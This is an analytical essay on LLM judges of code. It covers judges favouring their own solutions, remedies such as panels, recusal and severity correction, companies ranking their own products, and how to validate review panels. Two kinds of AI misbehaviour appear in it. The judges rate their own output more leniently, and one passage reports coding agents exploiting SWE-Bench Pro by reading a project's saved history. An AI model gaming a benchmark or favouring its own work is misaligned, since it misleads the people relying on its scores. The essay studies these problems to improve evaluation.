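One proposed cause of self-preference is that a judge recognises its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each solution. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified its own code and 0.72 when it failed to, which means judges were stricter with their own unrecognised code than with others' code.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) found that models barely recognise their own code. They showed five models one solution to a Python exercise at a time and asked each model whether it had written it. They averaged the share of its own code that the model claimed and the share of other code that it said it had not written. Guessing would give 50%, and the results ranged from 49% to 58%.

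When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified its own solution 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, which usually wrote shorter code, and 32% of the time against GPT-5, which usually wrote longer code. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the shortest code and picked the wrong solution about 70% of the time against every opponent.

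A model may therefore claim to have written some code only because the code looks polished. The same polish could make the model more willing to believe that the code works. This would produce the split that Pombal and colleagues found even if recognising its own code had no effect on the model's verdict.

### Familiar style

A judge may also favour code that resembles what it would write, without identifying the author. Researchers estimate this familiarity with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Pombal and colleagues compared how each judge treated its own code and other models' code of similar perplexity. In the quarter of solutions with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48, so familiarity measured this way can't fully explain the preference. The other quarters contained too little of the judges' own code for a useful comparison.

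Experiments that change the code's style provide more direct evidence. Barkhordar and Thapa used a program to remove comments, docstrings (descriptions at the start of a function) and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects), and to give local variables neutral names. The code passed its tests as often as before. When judges chose the better of two solutions in their original style, only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own, even though the judges were told to put correctness first and disregard comments and formatting. That preference disappeared after these changes.

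In a test on ordinary text, Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style. Before the rewriting, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than the outside judges did. Afterwards the gap was 7.2 points, which suggests that style isn't the only cause of the bias in ordinary text.

Added comments hardly affected the Faros judge, but it scored one patch at a time, while Haiku had to choose the better of two programs. If both programs seem correct, a judge that has to choose one may do so based on style.

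### Shared misconceptions

The simplest explanation for much self-preference may be that the model repeats as judge the mistake it made as author. In the billing example, the agent treated the month as enough to identify a bill. If the same model reviews the change in a new session, it may well do so again and approve the faulty cache key. It would make the same error when reviewing another author's code, so the approval doesn't require a preference for its own.

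*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this account with tests on mathematics, factual questions and code. Judges were especially likely to favour their own wrong answers on tasks they did badly. A judge that can't solve a problem has trouble recognising a wrong solution to it, and its own wrong solution follows reasoning that it already accepts.

Different models share some of these misconceptions. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that all 12 models' code failed, so any verdict of "pass" was a mistake. Five judges from different families made the same mistakes somewhat more often than chance would predict, but far from always. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

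Copying a judge's mistake into another model's program would directly separate misconception from preference. If the judge accepted that program as readily as its own, a shared misconception would be enough to explain the result. The comparison on jointly failed tests comes close, but two programs can fail the same test because of different mistakes.

The right remedy depends on why a model favours its own code. Removing comments can reduce a preference for a familiar style, but it won't help a judge that has misunderstood the task. Catching that mistake requires a test, or a reviewer with a different understanding of the task.

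### Criteria instead of a choice between two answers

Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges chose the better of two answers than when they checked answers against criteria. The researchers compared the two methods on IFEval, a set of prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. They left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money, and did not repeat the comparison on code.

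Judges that gave each answer a single overall score showed about as little self-preference as judges that checked each answer against criteria, so splitting the judgment into criteria may not be what reduced it. More likely, self-preference fell because neither method shows the judge its own answer beside another model's.

A study of medical questions fits this explanation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Removing the list of criteria barely changed the gap, which was 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions, but the models saw all the answers side by side in both cases.

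When a comparison is unavoidable, judging one quality at a time can still reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and let the majority decide. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models where it was strongest.

### Mixed panels

A judge's self-preference matters less when the judge has only one of several votes. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B on the LiveCodeBench solutions by majority vote. The next table compares each judge's ratio for its own code with the panel's ratio for that code.

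| Author of the code | Judging itself | Judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel greatly reduced GPT-5's relative advantage but still accepted its failures about four times as readily as those of unrelated models. GPT-5's own vote could not have caused this alone, because at least two other judges had to agree with it each time. The panel accepted Llama's and Gemma's failures less than half as readily as those of unrelated models. This suggests that the remaining advantage goes mostly to strong programmers, whose mistakes are harder to see.

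The ratio can also fall because a panel accepts more of other models' faulty code, even if it accepts no less of GPT-5's. Judging alone, GPT-5 accepted only 1.9% of unrelated models' faulty code, while Llama and Gemma each accepted more than half, so adding them could easily have made the panel more lenient overall. A team that wants to know whether a panel helps should look at both acceptance rates as well as the ratio.

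Pombal and colleagues conclude that choosing accurate members reduces a panel's self-preference more than choosing members from different model families. Their analysis doesn't support this for code. For each of 2,497 possible panels, they averaged the members' individual ratios instead of measuring the panel's votes. Panels with more accurate members also had higher average ratios, which is to be expected because the most accurate judge has a ratio of 20. A panel can avoid the problem more directly by not letting a model vote on its own code, an option covered in the next section.

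### Hidden names

Hiding the author's name has little effect on self-preference. On 200 of the medical questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking with every answer labelled with the model that wrote it. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions too high when the names were hidden and 1.15 when they were visible.

The models in this study are recent, and their bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study compared different judges' rankings of the same answer, so better answers can't explain the bias. It had no doctors' ratings to use as ground truth, so it can't show which judge was right. It also did not test code, where a judge can often check a claim by working through the program. It is still reasonable to expect a similar result for code, because a judge that responds to style or shares the author's misconceptions can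 favour its own code without being told who wrote it. Hiding names is still worthwhile because labels can shift verdicts in other ways, as the experiments on reputation showed.

### Neutral style and longer reasoning

Removing a program's style goes further than removing its author's name. Barkhordar and Thapa's method takes little compute because it needs no language model, and it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. However, a classifier trained to identify who wrote the code could still tell the authors apart in most pairs, so a judge might also find other cues. The method also removes the comments and names that a reviewer needs to assess readability. A panel could avoid this problem by judging correctness on the neutral version and readability on the original, though nobody has tested that arrangement.

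The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on IFEval. Raising reasoning effort from low to high moved GPT-5's ratio from 1.71 to 1.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.56 to 1.63, with wide margins of error. Checking a rule such as a ban on commas takes little reasoning, so extra effort could correct less. Working out what a program does is harder, so a longer analysis is more likely to expose the judge's own mistake.

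## How can coding models be ranked when the judge is one of them?

Suppose model A's code deserves 70 points out of 100 and model B's deserves 72. If A is the judge and adds four points to its own score, A wins by 74 to 72. The same bonus would hardly matter between a strong model and a weak one, but people mostly use rankings to choose between models that are close.

Running more tasks wouldn't correct A's false win. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that more data narrows the margin of error around a biased score without removing the bias, so the win would only look more certain. The organiser has to change who judges whom or correct the scores afterwards.

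### Outside judges and mixed panels

The simplest remedy is to use a judge that isn't being ranked. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that explains policies to students, used GPT-5.4 to judge seven models, including itself, and it ranked itself first. The researchers then had two outside models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, rescore all seven. They considered the ranking robust, but their test was too small to confirm or rule out self-preference.

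When the models being ranked are the best available, any outside model is likely to be a weaker judge and may miss faults that one of them would have caught.

The organiser can instead keep A as a judge and add others. If two neutral judges join A, the four-point bonus raises A's average by 1.3 points, and B still leads by 0.7. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills, relies partly on this dilution. Its three judges come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have models in the test. The study found self-preference mainly in the Google judge.

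But a panel like this can be unfair to companies without a judge on it. If each of the three judges gave its own company's models four extra points, those models' average scores would all rise by 1.3 points relative to the other companies' models.

### The trap in recusal

A panel can also use recusal, where a judge grades every contestant except itself. This removes the bonus from self-grading and keeps a strong judge on the panel, but the contestants no longer all have the same judges.

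Suppose three models, A, B and C, all write code that deserves 70 points. As judges, A scores code five points too high, B scores it five points too low, and C scores it correctly. None of them favours itself, and each grades only the other two.

| Contestant | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65 | 70 | 67.5 |
| B | 75 | – | 70 | 72.5 |
| C | 75 | 65 | – | 70 |

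B beats A by five points, although their code is equally good, because A grades leniently, B grades strictly, and neither model's grades count toward its own score.

AI judges can differ widely in severity. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 models graded one another's conversations and their own. The average score a judge gave ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, and the average score a contestant received ranged from 0.33 to 0.63, so the choice of judge affected a score about as much as the choice of contestant.

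A benchmark of scientific work shows how recusal can backfire. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues at K-Dense, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to the company's scientific agent. Three judges scored the results from 0 to 10 without seeing the models' names. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested. These are the scores of the top two models.

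| Contestant | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | Score from Grok 4.5 | Score from Qwen 3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.01 | 8.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.15 | 8.29 |

Sol leads by 0.42 points on average, but only because of the scores it gave as a judge, since both other judges put Opus first. The published scores imply that recusing Sol from judging its own work would widen its lead to 0.49. Sol was the strictest judge and gave itself a lower score than the others gave it, so removing that score raises Sol's average and leaves Opus's at 6.40.

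A judge that doesn't rank its own work can still favour other models from its family. Sol ranked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second of the nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. *Play Favorites* (2025) likewise found that judges from the GPT and Claude families overrated other models in their own families. An organiser can extend recusal to the whole family, but then more contestants face different panels, so differences in the judges' severity affect the ranking more.

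It isn't always clear which models belong to the same family, either. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). A rule based on company names would let Kimi grade Composer. Cursor says that its further training accounts for about 85% of the computing work in Composer, so the two models may no longer write code in very similar ways.

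### Correcting for severity

In the invented example, the organiser can measure the judges' severity by comparing their grades for the same contestant. A gave C ten points more than B did, and gave B five points more than C did, so A is ten points more lenient than B and five points more lenient than C. Once the organiser subtracts these differences, all three contestants have 70 points.

Psychologists who study exams use a more general version of this correction, the many-facet Rasch model. It treats the chance of each grade as depending on the contestant's ability, the task's difficulty and the judge's severity, and estimates all three together.

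The correction assumes that each judge is equally severe with every contestant it grades. If A were strict only with B, the correction would count this partly as strictness in A and partly as weakness in B. The judges also have to grade some of the same contestants so that their severity can be compared.

Severity has to be taken into account to detect self-preference at all. Brueckner and colleagues use this formula:

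self-preference = (judge's score for itself − its average for the others) − (other judges' score for it − their average for the others)

For Sol, the published averages give (7.90 − 5.05) − (8.11 − 6.09), or 0.83 points. Sol graded its own code strictly, but it graded other models' code much more strictly. The same calculation gives only 0.11 for Grok.

On average, Sol scored the other eight models about a point lower than the other judges did. Adding that point to Sol's grade for Opus gives a third version of the result, and removing Sol from the panel gives a fourth.

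| Method | Leader |
|---|---|
| Average all three judges | Sol by 0.42 |
| Recuse Sol from its own work | Sol by 0.49 |
| Recuse Sol and correct for its severity | Sol by 0.15 |
| Remove Sol from the panel | Opus by 0.12 |

The correction doesn't settle which model ranks first because it assumes Sol was equally strict with every model, when its extra strictness ranged from 0.37 points for one model to 1.82 for Opus. Brueckner and colleagues prefer the ranking from the other judges but treat first place as unresolved, which seems right. No human scored the work, so Sol may have marked Opus down unfairly or may have detected real faults that the other two judges missed.

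A statistical model can include a judge's favouritism as well as its severity. In the one Katoch and colleagues propose for pairwise comparisons, the chance that one model beats another depends on their abilities, the order of the answers and the judge's affinity for each model. With a single judge, a model's ability and the judge's affinity for it affect the results in exactly the same way, so the data can't separate them and the method needs judges from other families.

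Katoch and colleagues applied their model to MT-Bench and estimated that GPT-4's bias toward models from its own provider would turn an even contest into about 60 to 40 in their favour. They give no margin of error. The full correction raised the scores of models with ties to the judge's provider, although removing favouritism alone should lower them. The correction also adjusted for order and length, so it is hard to tell what caused the rise.

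An organiser also can't deduct a standard amount for self-preference. Chae and colleagues found that the effect varied widely between judges, and that the average was not significant once their analysis allowed for this variation. Severity isn't fixed either. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), rewording the instructions for grading essays considerably changed the order of the judges from strict to lenient. An organiser should therefore measure severity with the same instructions used in the contest.

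### Which rankings can imperfect judges recover?

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when judges can rank models correctly even if nobody knows the right answers or how often the judges err. They assumed unlimited data, so chance doesn't affect the ranking. The result depends on whether the score has two levels, such as pass and fail, or more.

With two levels, sound and faulty, the pass-rate formula in the first section shows that a judge ranks contestants correctly if it has the same error rates for all of them and is more likely to pass sound code than faulty code. The organiser can rank them without knowing these error rates, but needs the rates to calculate the true share of sound code.

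This fails with three grade levels. Suppose a judge rates patches as bad (0 points), fair (1) or good (2), and treats contestants X and Y identically.

| Contestant | Judge's grades: bad / fair / good | True average if the judge is always right | True average if the judge calls half of all bad patches fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% / 50% / 30% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Y | 10% / 75% / 15% | 1.05 | 0.95 |

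In the last column, the true share of bad patches is twice what the judge reported, which hurts X more. The grades are the same under both assumptions, so more grading can't show which model is better without outside knowledge of the judge's errors.

The geometry in the paper's title explains the difference. With two levels, each contestant is a point on a line between "always fails" and "always passes", and a judge's errors move the points closer together but keep their order. With three levels, the points lie in a triangle, and which direction counts as "better" depends on how the judge confuses the levels. The order may still be clear for contestants that are far apart but unclear for close ones.

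Self-judging breaks the assumption that a judge treats all contestants alike. Vossler and colleagues prove that two-level rankings can still be recovered if each judge treats every contestant except itself consistently and there are at least two such judges and four contestants. In the following example, A and B are both judges and contestants, while C and D only compete.

| Judge | Patches passed: A | B | C | D |
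|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 74% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 58% | – | 50% | 60% |

Models A and B can be compared through C and D, whose patches they both judge. On this scale A is better than B, although judge A passes 74% of B's patches and judge B passes only 58% of A's. Judge A's pass rate for B is 70% of the way from its rate for C to its rate for D, while judge B's pass rate for A is 80% of the way. Correcting only for severity would wrongly rank B first. Judge A passes an average of 15 percentage points more of C's and D's patches than judge B does, and subtracting 15 from B's 74% leaves 59%, just above A's 58%. The scale based on C and D ranks them correctly because it also accounts for how widely each judge spreads its verdicts.

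Vossler and colleagues tested a statistical method based on these ideas on 19 models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as judges. They barred each judge from grading any model from its own family. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, this exclusion raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.76 to 0.82. A simple average of the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.72. On another question set, MMLU Pro, the exclusion lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.82. Excluding a family discards useful grades along with biased ones, so it doesn't always help.

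The method did worse on a set of mathematics problems with three score levels, where its 95% intervals contained a model's true rank only 56% of the time. Coverage rose to 90% when the method allowed for much less consistent judges. None of these tests involved code, but the theory still gives organisers a reason to ask judges whether they would merge a patch rather than to grade it from 1 to 10.

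If an organiser can't rely on judges to be consistent, it needs ground truth for some of the patches. People or tests check a sample from each contestant, and the organiser corrects the judge's score by the average error they find. Every contestant has to be sampled, because Fiedler found that using a single set of error rates for all of them can produce the wrong winner. The samples also have to be large. If a judge misjudges 20% of patches, checking 100 from one contestant leaves a margin of error of about nine points. Reducing that to two points, the size of B's lead in the opening example, would take nearly 2,000 patches.

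### Models that grade each other

Some researchers make every contestant a judge. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models take turns setting a question and writing a reference answer. The other seven answered, and every model graded all the answers but its own. The researchers ran five rounds in mathematics and five in programming, with eight questions per round. The judges gave programs up to 100 points for qualities such as correctness, speed and readability.

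Guo and colleagues describe the rankings as highly stable, based on how often the same models came out on top in different rounds of the mathematics contest. On average, the top four overlapped by 70.7% between rounds, and the top model was the same 43.3% of the time. Random rankings of eight models would give 50% and 12.5%. The results are clearly better than chance, but the top model still often changed from one round to another.

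The programming results look more reliable. Averaged over the five rounds, the ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, which checks code with tests. But a high correlation is easier to achieve with only eight models, some of them far apart, than among close rivals.

The study also reports that OpenAI's three models favoured their own family. They gave one another's programs 79.9 points on average and other companies' programs 70.9, a gap of 9 points. For DeepSeek's two models, the gap was only 0.8 points. But these gaps reflect quality as well as favouritism, as Guo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Readers can use the published averages to work out how judges from other families scored the same models.

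| Family | Its lead over other models, according to its own judges | Its lead according to other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.8 | −1.8 | 2.6 |

The other judges also rated OpenAI's programs higher, which explains most of the OpenAI judges' apparent favouritism. DeepSeek's judges seemed neutral, but they rated DeepSeek's programs slightly above the rest, while the other judges rated them slightly below. The remaining differences for both families are small and could be due to chance, so they give no reason to single out OpenAI.

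Mutual grading costs only about $3.29 for a round of programming and doesn't depend on one judge, but it can't remove errors that the judges share. Letting contestants write the questions also creates a conflict of interest, since a model might set problems that suit its own family. At least three people checked every question and found none unsolvable, but that check wouldn't reveal a subtle advantage of this kind.

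### Companies that rank their own products

An organisation can have the same conflict of interest as a model. Cognition owns FrontierCode, sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (2026) put Cognition's annualised revenue at close to $900 million, so a good ranking could be worth a lot of money.

Cognition does publish unflattering results. In *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*, Cognition's own model, SWE-1.7, comes ninth of the ten models shown on FrontierCode 1.1, with 54.6%. The rank of an owner's model doesn't show whether a benchmark is fair or rigged, but this result rules out the crudest kind of favouritism, in which the owner's model always wins.

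Cognition also has business ties to the other contestants. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* describes the company as independent and as working closely with all the major model laboratories. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's authors, praises Claude Fable 5. None of this shows that the scores favour Claude, but it is a good reason to want someone else to run the benchmark.

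FrontierCode has several safeguards. Project maintainers write the criteria, programs check many of them, and Cognition has published its grading method. However, Lu and colleagues don't name the language model that grades code quality, so readers can't tell whether it is one of the models being ranked or related to one. They keep the tasks private so that models can't train on them, and they offer access to the evaluation only to companies that create models, which also have a stake in the results.

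Private tasks also give their owner an advantage, because the owner can see them and its rivals can't. Cognition reported results on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, and said it had checked that no project appeared in both its training tasks and the test. The FrontierCode announcement contains no such assurance.

A site can list a score that it didn't measure itself. Epoch AI lists results for FrontierCode 1.1, but it copies them from Cognition's leaderboard. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, lists a score of 50.0 for Cognition's newer SWE-2, with Devin as the harness and Cognition as the evaluator. Cognition therefore supplied the model, the harness, the benchmark and the grading. Disclosing this is useful, but it doesn't replace an independent measurement.

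Laboratories that report their own scores influence rankings in a different way, because even on someone else's benchmark they can choose the settings and decide which results to publish. Anthropic's 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, for example, comes from its own launch material. Comparisons between companies often mix such figures with new measurements, and a gap of a point or two means little when the set-ups differ. In its SWE-1.6 report, Cognition used OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.3-Codex, although its own best attempt with three harnesses was slightly lower, at 54.0%. The choice favoured OpenAI, a rival, and Cognition disclosed it.

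Cursor is in a similar position to Cognition. It takes the tasks for its benchmark, CursorBench, from real sessions with its product, and Epoch AI again relies on the company's own leaderboard. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored just behind a rival on CursorBench. An outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ran Composer on other tasks and also placed it below Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. This agreement makes Cursor's account of its own model more believable, though it doesn't validate every CursorBench score.

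Outsiders can inspect and repair a benchmark when its tasks are public. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how agents could exploit that benchmark by looking through a project's saved history. The center hid the history, blocked access to GitHub and released a repaired version. Outsiders can't do this for FrontierCode, whose tasks are private. But public tasks can end up in training data. A neutral organisation could instead run the private tasks and inspect a sample of the grades.

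Publishing each judge's scores separately is an easier safeguard, and it doesn't reveal the tasks. K-Dense also sells an agent and keeps its tasks private, though none of the nine contestants was its own product. Brueckner and colleagues reported each judge's scores, so readers can see that GPT-5.6 Sol came first only because of its own verdicts. The averages alone would have shown only that Sol led by 0.42 points.

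## How can a panel be tested before it is trusted?

To find out how often a panel is wrong, a team has to run it on code whose quality is already known. Every available kind of ground truth about that quality contains mistakes. The table shows how each kind could mislabel a change like the billing cache.

| Ground truth | How it can mark sound code as faulty | How it can mark faulty code as sound |
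|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | A test calls `clear_cache`, but the author named the function `reset_cache` | Every test uses the same customer |
| Defects planted on purpose | The planted change turns out to be harmless | The "clean" version already had a defect |
| Real past defects | The repair also touched a function that had nothing wrong with it | The repaired code has a second defect |
| Expert labels | The expert doesn't know that each server has its own cache | The expert overlooks the missing account number |
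| Maintainers' merge decisions | A maintainer dislikes the style | A maintainer merges the leak, and customers find it a month later |

These mistakes distort the panel's score. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect panel will appear to be wrong 5% of the time.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 older tasks and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many unfair tests remained.

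The audit covered 138 tasks that the model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmers fixed in the same change.

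The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because unfair tests are one reason a task is hard to solve. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, even though three engineers had approved each one. If a panel accepts a working patch that fails such a test, the team will wrongly count this as a false acceptance.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the official solutions or task descriptions from memory. As with the published designs in Mahmud's hardware study, a panel may therefore do better on old public tasks than on a company's new code.

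At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

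### What maintainers would merge

Even fair tests don't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written a patch. The patches came from agents using five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

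The maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that had passed the tests, depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they concluded that the patch did not fix the problem or broke something else.

METR also slipped in 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

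The results for human patches show a risk in using merge decisions as ground truth. A panel that accepted all 47 would have matched the projects' original decisions every time but disagreed with METR's maintainers on about 15. The maintainers' objections seem to have been mostly about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The AI patches still did poorly by this more forgiving standard, scoring roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

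The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted score of 50% could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it isn't clear whether the project or the maintainer was stricter.

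The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the study was harder than normal work, though the maintainers made it easier by ignoring the usual requirement to add tests. The models are also more than a year old. I would not use the rejection rate as an estimate for today's agents, but the gap between passing tests and deserving a merge is large enough to matter when choosing a ground truth.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 tasks, it found only one with a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, despite the apparent conflict, because OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, while many of the failures in METR's sample may simply have been bad patches. METR also asked whether a maintainer would merge the code, and a maintainer can reject a patch that works.

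### Defects in a known place

Planting defects is an easy way for a team to get labels, but a panel's recall on planted defects probably overstates its recall on real ones. Artificial bugs can be easier to find, as they were in Mahmud's study.

Real past defects avoid this problem but need careful checking. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested systems that search a single function for security flaws. They used flaws disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026, after the model's training data ended, and collected the functions that programmers had changed to fix them. They inspected 60 of these functions by hand and discarded 10 because the flaw was somewhere else, so relying on the project's history alone would have mislabelled one in six.

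Each of the remaining 50 functions came with its repaired version, which helps to expose flaws reported by luck. One single-model reviewer reported the known flaw in 34 of the faulty functions but also in 8 of the repaired ones, apparently because it had learned to flag that kind of function rather than to recognise the fault.

Counting only known defects understates precision, because reviewers also find real defects that nobody knew about. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding that their own system, Creed, reported for each function. Of the 50 findings, 23 described the known defect, 14 described other real defects and 13 were false. Counting only the known defects would put precision at 46% instead of 74%.

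An expert can check such findings, but a team should ask where its "expert" labels come from. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 sets of code, of which people had scored only 15. A model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39, which the paper reports as a weakness. Testing a judge against such labels partly measures whether its judgments match another model's.

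### A test that a team can run

A reasonable test would use about 200 sound and 200 faulty changes from the company's own recent work. Two engineers would label each change separately, without seeing the panel's verdict, and then settle their disagreements. Software tests can help them, but a failed test shouldn't decide the label by itself. The faulty changes should include defects that panels are likely to miss, such as those that break another program.

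The team has to look for faulty changes deliberately. If 7.5% of its changes are faulty, a random sample would need about 2,700 changes to include 200 faulty ones. Because half of the changes in the test sample are faulty, the team should recalculate the share of rejections that are justified, using the real proportion of faulty changes.

The team should set aside half of the sample until it has chosen its prompts, models and voting rule. Otherwise it will pick settings that happen to suit these 400 changes and overestimate how well those settings work on new ones.

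### What 48 out of 50 means

Testing a panel also requires deciding whether its findings describe the labelled defect. Liu and Böhme used GPT-5.4 for this and checked its decisions against those of two doctoral students in security, who independently judged 50 findings and agreed on all of them. The model's decisions matched theirs on 48 (96%).

A common formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, takes the observed share *p* and the number of items *n*:

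(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*)

For 48 out of 50, the interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%, so the judge's error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 13%. The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows for a reviewer with a measured error rate of 10%.

| Items checked | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4% to 21% |
| 200 | 7% to 15% |
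| 1,000 | 8% to 12% |

These intervals assume that the items are independent. The team would learn less from 50 findings about the same change than from findings about 50 different changes.

The 96% also obscures how often the judge rejected true matches. Both of its mistakes were false rejections, in which it rejected a finding that matched the known flaw. The published totals suggest that the judge accepted about 7 of the 50 findings. Adding the 2 it wrongly rejected gives about 9 true matches, so the false rejection rate was roughly 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%. A judge that rejected all 50 findings would still have scored about 82%.

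False acceptances are less of a concern in this study because Liu and Böhme also checked every finding the judge accepted, across all the systems, and found only one mistake. The judge was strict, so the paper's recall figures are probably a little too low. A team that checked only overall agreement would not know which kind of error the judge tended to make.

### A fair opponent for the panel

The panel should be compared with the best single reviewer the team can get for the same money. For the price of a panel's five model calls, for example, a single reviewer could use a more expensive model or reason for longer. The team should choose this reviewer using the first half of the sample, because the top score among several reviewers is partly due to luck.

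Liu and Böhme report what each of their systems used, which most studies of panels leave out. VulTrial is a panel in which one agent reports flaws and three others debate and filter the reports. The other systems in the table make a single call per function, and all four systems use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System | Tokens per function | Known flaws found (of 50) | Findings per known flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
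| VulTrial, four agents | 17,300 | 21 | 3.3 |
| Short prompt | 2,700 | 27 | 5.2 |
| Extended reasoning | 3,900 | 34 | 11.3 |
| Creed, step-by-step prompt | 8,500 | 39 | 7.9 |

The panel, VulTrial, used the most tokens and found the fewest flaws, but it also left people with the least to read. Counting only the first two findings for each function allows a comparison at equal reading effort. Creed and VulTrial then both produce 2.9 findings per known flaw, but Creed finds 34 of the flaws and VulTrial finds 20. I think this is the right kind of comparison, but Liu and Böhme built Creed, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

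When a panel and a single reviewer judge the same changes, only the changes on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose that, out of 200 faulty changes, the panel catches 20 that the single reviewer misses, and misses 10 that the single reviewer catches. The panel's catch rate is then five percentage points higher. But if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten, so this evidence is too weak to justify buying the panel.

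### Removing one part at a time

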